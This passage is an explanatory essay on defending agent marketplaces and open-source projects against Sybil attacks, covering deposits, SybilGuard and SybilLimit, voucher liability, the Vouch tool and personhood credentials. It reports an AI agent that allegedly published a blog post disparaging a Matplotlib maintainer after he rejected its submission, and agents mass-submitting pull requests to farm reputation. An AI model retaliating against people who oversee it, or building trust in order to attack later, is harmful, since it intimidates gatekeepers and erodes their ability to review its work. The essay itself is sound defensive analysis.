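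Lido is a service that helps people earn returns by supporting the Ethereum blockchain. According to Lido's *Penalties*, when someone reports an operator who runs its computers, Lido first locks the disputed part of the operator's bond and destroys it only if the report is confirmed. This is a useful safeguard for operators, who can use the money again if Lido cancels the report or the lock expires. Destroying the money also prevents accusers from profiting by collecting it, whereas the punishers in the caste simulation gained more by beating liars.

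If the penalty is larger than the bond, Lido records the rest as a debt and takes it from the operator's later deposits and rewards. An operator that never returned under the same name would leave the debt unpaid, so an agent platform that copied this rule would still need the original deposit to cover the whole loss.

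## Vouching by peers and by identity issuers

An honest newcomer with no money can't pay a deposit, but someone with an established identity may still vouch for it. This could be a peer in the same network or an issuer that checks who people are and gives each person a credential.

Douceur pointed out that a principal's fake names can vouch for one another. But those names also need links to honest members, and the principal has to fool or pay a real person to get each link.

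### Few links between honest members and fakes

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) built SybilGuard, a defence based on this difference. They wanted to avoid a central issuer, partly because users around the world might never agree on one, and partly because demands for payment or sensitive information could scare people away.

SybilGuard treats the network as a map of identities. A link joins two identities whose owners know each other well, for example as colleagues or relatives, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. A link between an honest member and a fake identity is called an attack edge. In the small network below, Mal has won Eva's trust and created 1,000 more identities behind her own.

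```
Ana ---- Ben                          F1
 |        |                          /
Cara --- Dev --- Eva ============ Mal ---- F2
                     attack edge     \
                                      F3 ... F1000
```

Mal can add as many identities as she likes, but the only way from her side to the honest side is through Eva. A large crowd behind so few links is unusual in a real social network. No member can see the whole map, though, and finding the narrowest bottleneck in a large network takes too much computation. SybilGuard therefore uses random routes:

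1. **Fixed directions.** Each member randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps to that pairing. In the example, Eva sends everything from Mal on to Dev. Dev sends everything from Eva to Ben, Ben sends everything from Dev to Ana, and Ana sends everything from Ben to Cara.
2. **Registration.** Each identity sends its public key along a route of fixed length, and the members on the route store it. They keep only one key for each incoming link and number of steps travelled.
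3. **Acceptance.** A member accepts a stranger only if their two routes cross and the member at the crossing has the stranger's key on file.

With routes of five steps, Mal's key travels through Eva, Dev, Ben and Ana to Cara. F1 starts one step further back, so its key follows the same path but stops at Ana. Every key from Mal's side enters through the same link, so only five slots are available to all 1,001 identities. Mal can break the rules on her own side and choose which identities fill those slots, but she can't add a sixth slot.

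With g attack edges and routes of w steps, at most g × w fakes can get in. Five fakes would still equal the honest members in a group of five, so the protection is only useful in a large network. Honest strangers usually get in because long routes from two honest members tend to cross, much as two people in a modest crowd are likely to share a birthday. In a simulated network of a million members, routes of roughly 2,000 steps were long enough for this, and SybilGuard wrongly rejected only a few percent of honest members.

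### From 2,000 fakes per link to ten

At 2,000 fakes per attack edge, an attacker with 500 such edges could match a million honest members. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, cuts this to about ten fakes per attack edge by replacing the long route with many short ones and comparing only the last edge of each.

Short routes are safer because they are less likely to cross to the attacker's side. If a network has n honest members and g attack edges, a route of l steps from a randomly chosen honest member has at most a g × l / n chance of crossing an attack edge. With 100 attack edges and a million honest members, that limit is 20% for a route of 2,000 steps and 0.15% for one of 15 steps.

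| In a simulated network of a million honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges at which the limit on fakes breaks down | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest members | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

These limits add to the entry cost c. Suppose that winning one person's trust takes $500 worth of effort or bribes. Each accepted fake then costs 25 cents under SybilGuard and $50 under SybilLimit. If receivers expose one lie in four, these costs deter lies worth up to 6 cents under SybilGuard and up to $12.50 under SybilLimit.

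### Real networks are less tidy

Both protocols assume that attackers find it hard to win trust and that the honest part of the network is fast mixing. In a fast-mixing network, the position of a random walk soon stops depending on where the walk started, and the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. When Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard, nobody had confirmed that real social networks are fast mixing. For SybilLimit, they tested data from the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps mixed well.

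Later work was less encouraging. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), a survey, notes that the evaluation of SybilGuard and similar systems had deleted the members with the fewest links, which greatly speeds up mixing. Those members probably include many newcomers, who need somebody to vouch for them. *SybilFrame* (2015) cites measurements in which real networks mixed more slowly than theory predicted, and attributes this to the small communities that people form around a place, a school or a career. Routes from two such communities may never cross, so honest members reject each other. Longer routes would help them, but would also let in more fakes. The problem extends beyond these two protocols, because *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) lists fast mixing and trustworthy links as assumptions of five leading schemes.

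The assumption about trust did worse on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Its operators gave researchers access to confirmed fake accounts and the site's logs. According to *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), most fakes blended in extremely well with normal users. They befriended real people directly instead of clustering behind a few links. *SybilFrame* reports that many honest Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, out of courtesy or to gain followers.

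A limit per link is useless against such fakes. An attacker with 100 fake accounts, each with 50 real friends, has 5,000 links to real users (attack edges). A limit of ten fakes per link would allow 50,000 fakes, 500 times as many as the attacker has.

Yu and colleagues had asked for much stronger ties than online friendship, so the evidence from Renren and Twitter shows only that their protocols don't work on ordinary friend lists. Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi (2013) reviewed the field in *Sok* and recommended the more modest aim of having a member identify trustworthy identities only in its own part of the network.

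Links between AI agents would be even weaker evidence of trust, because an agent can approve a thousand requests in a minute. A useful map of trust among agents would have to record which of their principals trust each other.

### Making the voucher share the loss

SybilGuard limits how many fakes get in through Eva, but Eva loses nothing when they misbehave. A network can give her a reason to be careful by making whoever vouched share the penalty.

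Suppose Vera has spent two years earning 100 points of standing in a marketplace, and each point is worth one unit of future income to her. She vouches for a newcomer, Ned. The marketplace takes 40 points from a voucher whenever somebody she vouched for is caught lying, and it requires at least 40 points to vouch. If Ned is caught, Vera drops to 60 points. After a second such case, she has 20 and can't vouch for anyone.

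The lie in the earlier example is worth 10 to the liar and has a one-in-four chance of exposure. If Ned will lie with probability q, and Vera loses 40 if his lie is exposed, her expected loss from vouching for him is q × 0.25 × 40, or 10q. If she gains 1 from vouching, perhaps as a fee, she should vouch for Ned only when q is below 10%.

Ned himself loses no more than before, since he can still replace his name for 5. Liability affects him indirectly, by making the next voucher harder to find. It directly affects a principal that vouches for its own new names. Such a principal can discard "Ned" cheaply, but Ned's exposure now damages "Vera", which took two years to build. When one party controls both identities, lying fails to pay only when

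p × (min(D, c) + min(V, cᵥ)) > b

where V is the voucher's penalty and cᵥ is the cost of replacing the voucher with an equally trusted identity. The table uses c = 5 and V = 40. For a seller of vouches, it counts the price as part of what a new name costs.

| Who vouches for the liar | Liar's total loss when exposed | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 1.25 | Yes |
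| An honest member it deceived | 5 | 1.25 | Yes, while it can find new vouchers |
| Its own identity, which would cost 100 to replace | 45 | 11.25 | No |
| Its own identity, which would cost 8 to replace | 13 | 3.25 | Yes |
| A seller who charges 40 | 45 | 11.25 | No |
| A seller who charges 6 | 11 | 2.75 | Yes |

Liability therefore works only if the voucher's identity is persistent. A principal that can build another "Vera" for 8 will abandon her too, no matter how large her penalty is.

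### Sold vouches, collusion and outsiders

Selling vouches is a problem when the seller has little to lose. A seller who expects to lose 40 when the buyer is caught will charge at least 40, so the buyer bears the penalty through the price. But a member who is about to leave the marketplace has no further use for her standing and might sell a vouch for 6, and a thief who has broken into her account would charge even less. The marketplace could hold a deposit from each member who vouches until the newcomer has proved itself, which would give even departing members something to lose.

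Collusion is harder to deter. If members earn standing from one another's praise, a ring of them can restore whatever a voucher loses, so the 40-point penalty has no lasting effect. The penalty has to take something the ring can't produce for itself, such as money or the approval of outsiders. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes a system called MagMell that would require vouchers to put up stakes and newcomers to serve a probation. It would give more weight to endorsements from other research communities and, like Lido, destroy lost stakes.

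MagMell exists only as a specification. In simulations, it rarely settled criticism of a paper, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Voucher liability would probably have the same weakness, since a marketplace can't charge Vera for Ned's lie unless it can prove that he lied.

Careful vouching hurts honest outsiders most. With a limit of 10%, Vera should refuse a stranger she thinks is 85% likely to be honest. If the marketplace raises her penalty to 100 to discourage members from selling vouches, her limit falls to 4%. She will then vouch mostly for people she already knows, and a capable newcomer without connections may find nobody to vouch for them. Newcomers in the cheap pseudonyms game could at least earn their place by accepting worse treatment at first, but someone who needs a voucher and knows no members doesn't have that option.

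### Open-source projects under pressure

The open-source software community is moving towards explicit vouching. Volunteers called maintainers look after each project, and anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request. If a maintainer merges the change, it becomes part of the software. A contributor's history of merged changes has long served as a sign of skill and commitment, because each change used to take real work.

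AI agents have made such a history much easier to produce. In February 2026, an agent account named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories within days. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent also emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, offering to contribute. It introduced itself as autonomous and cited at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, another open-source project. Lawson works for the security company Socket, which warned that agents could farm reputations this way and later use them to attack important software.

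The agent disclosed that it was an AI, and its changes may all have been useful. But a principal planning an attack would also submit good work first.

Figures on OpenClaw suggest how quickly an agent can gain such credentials. Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* reports that weekly pull requests rose from two in December to 3,400 in February, while the share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. Even at 9.3%, six merged changes would take about 65 attempts on average, and one contributor submitted 106 in a single day. Greptile has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells automated code review and argues that projects will need to check senders' reputations, but it also reviews OpenClaw's pull requests and can count them.

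Projects can require contributors to disclose AI use but can't force them to be honest, as LinuxSecurity points out, so these rules help only with people who follow them. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, already had rules on disclosure, identity checks and human oversight when an incident in 2026 exposed their limits.

Maintainers who turn contributors away can also face retaliation. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project wasn't accepting work from AI. The agent then allegedly published a blog post disparaging him. If such retaliation becomes common, fewer maintainers will want to denounce anyone in public.

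### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. Posting as mitchellh, he wrote that AI had removed the natural barrier to entry that once let projects trust contributors by default. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026), the tool is experimental and Ghostty uses it.

A project keeps a plain text file of the people it has vouched for or denounced. Collaborators with sufficient rights add a name by writing "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment, with a reason if they wish. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks up the account and can close the request automatically. A project can require every contributor to be vouched for or block only those it has denounced, and this choice largely determines whether whitewashing works.

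| Setting | Unknown account | Denounced account | How a denounced person gets back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch required | Blocked | Blocked | Opens a new account and persuades somebody to vouch for it |
| Only denounced accounts blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Opens a new account |

Under the lenient setting, denunciation is a deferred penalty that a contributor can escape by opening a new account. The strict setting also makes the contributor win a maintainer's trust again, which is harder for an agent to automate than registration.

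The documentation mentions no penalty for members who vouch for a bad contributor. Each project decides who may vouch and what happens after a vouch or a denunciation, so a project could add one. It would also have to record who vouched, because the file's standard format lists only the contributor's name, the platform and optional details. In a later release, mitchellh added a second file where a project can name the people allowed to vouch.

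Projects can also use one another's lists, so that a person trusted in one is automatically trusted in others. Honest contributors then don't need to find someone to vouch for them in every project, and an account denounced in one project can be denounced in the others too. But sharing lists also makes a careless vouch more valuable to an attacker. If 20 projects accept a list, a false badge on it may be worth 20 times as much, and a penalty that suited one project would be far too small.

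In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer presented an index that collects Vouch files from across the code-hosting site GitHub and calculates a score for each person. Vouches from popular projects count for more, and the developer plans to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Weighting vouches by popularity is better than just counting them, since anyone can create empty projects that vouch for a fake account. But GitHub measures popularity by the stars that accounts give, so an attacker with many accounts can use them to star those projects.

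### One credential per person

A maintainer who vouches for an account may know its work well without knowing whether its owner has ten other accounts. An identity issuer can check this if it sees a passport, a face or some other evidence that a person can't easily duplicate.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who. The issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder uses it to create a separate pseudonym for each website. Cryptography prevents websites from linking the pseudonyms to each other or to the holder, even if the websites cooperate with the issuer. The scheme has the same aim as Friedman and Resnick's names, which are free but can't be replaced. It relies on AI systems not yet being able to turn up in person or break modern encryption.

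A person could use such a credential to show that an agent acts for somebody real. Suppose Priya runs 100 agents in a marketplace under her one pseudonym there. If the marketplace bans the pseudonym, it removes all 100 agents and blocks any she creates later, because they would need the same pseudonym.

The marketplace should also limit how much business Priya's agents can do in total. If each of the 100 told a lie worth 10 on the same morning, she would gain 1,000 before anybody reacted. A ban that cost her 400 in future business would deter a single lie, but not 100 at once.

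### Why an agent's own ID is not enough

An issuer could instead give each agent its own ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Each ID would come with information such as safety certifications and whom to contact to shut the instance down. This would help a customer check an unfamiliar agent before dealing with it and help an investigator trace an incident. But a principal can start another instance at any time, and the new one would be entitled to its own ID.

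Agents are hard to count because software has no natural unit. Two copies of an agent can be identical, so a network must either give them the same identifier or issue a separate one for each copy.

| What the identifier is tied to | How many one principal can have | Whom a ban affects |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | One per model, shared with its other users | Everyone who uses the model |
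| A running instance | As many as it can start | That instance |
| A cryptographic key | As many as it can generate | Whatever uses that key |
| A person whom an issuer has checked | One from each issuer | All the agents that person runs on the site |

Only the last kind limits how many fresh starts one party can get. An agent ID can still be useful alongside it, because a principal with 100 agents needs to know which one misbehaved, and customers need to know which one they are dealing with.

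Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine several of these identifiers in a design called ABCD. The letters stand for an algorithmic fingerprint of the model, a behavioural fingerprint of how the agent performs over time, a cryptographic identity and a delegation from a human. The behavioural fingerprint is meant to reveal when an owner has secretly replaced the model behind a trusted name, a problem Hu and colleagues also raised. The delegation authorises the agent for a limited time and ties its actions to a responsible person and to collateral pledged in advance.

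Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid cryptographic identities at almost no cost, and they claim to prove that their design resists Sybil attacks under its stated assumptions. But they also let people log in through existing methods, such as a web account or a simple cryptographic identifier, and one person can have many of either. If a principal opens 50 web accounts and delegates one agent from each, every agent has a valid delegation from what looks like a different human. The collateral may still deter the principal, but delegation alone doesn't limit how many such agents one principal can have unless the issuer ensures that each person enrols only once.

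Some proposed blockchain standards focus on the agent rather than its owner. Xia and colleagues describe one, ERC-8126, under which agents register themselves, pass several layers of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. The score can help customers spot a badly built agent, but it doesn't show whether the same principal is behind the next ten agents.

Many principals are companies, and a person limited to one credential may still be able to set up several companies, each running its own agents. A scheme that gives credentials to companies would have to trace them to their owners, or accept that an owner can get a fresh start by paying to register a new company.

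### Privacy, power and rented credentials

Personhood credentials could end anonymity online. Adler and colleagues address this with the separate pseudonyms, which keep a person's activity on one website from being connected with their activity on another. This protects people well if the cryptography works, but, as with Friedman and Resnick's narrow arenas, a principal banned from one marketplace can start afresh on the next. Anonymity also protects a cheat from being sued. Ramil and colleagues instead design delegation to be traceable to a person who can be held liable.

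A second objection concerns the issuer's power. Yu and colleagues had already warned that a central authority is a single point of failure. An issuer that refuses or withdraws a credential could shut a person out of every service that demands one, and people without official documents or a nearby office may never get one. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person. But with five issuers, a principal banned from a website would get four more chances there, unless the issuers shared a list of their customers, as Friedman and Resnick suggested. Four is still far fewer than a principal gets where names are free, and allowing them may be acceptable if it avoids depending on one issuer.

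Holders can also rent out their credentials, which works much like selling a vouch. The price depends on what the lender stands to lose. A lender who sells through the same marketplace would lose her own access if it banned the borrower. A lender who has never heard of the marketplace loses nothing and might rent out a credential for 5, far below the 40 needed to deter the lie in the running example.

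Issuers can make renting harder by letting credentials expire and requiring people to prove periodically that they still control them. A willing lender can pass those checks, so they raise the price of renting without stopping it. Scale is a bigger obstacle. An attacker can use a script to create 10,000 names on a network where names are free. Renting that many would require finding 10,000 lenders and, at 5 each, paying them 50,000, and any of them could report the scheme.

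A marketplace can make up for some of these weaknesses by also asking for a deposit. It could seize the money from a cheat without learning the cheat's legal name, even if the cheat had rented the credential. A principal with its own credential could qualify for a smaller deposit, because it would have fewer chances to return after cheating. But the marketplace can't tell whether a credential is rented or used by its owner, so the discount must be smaller than the price of renting one.
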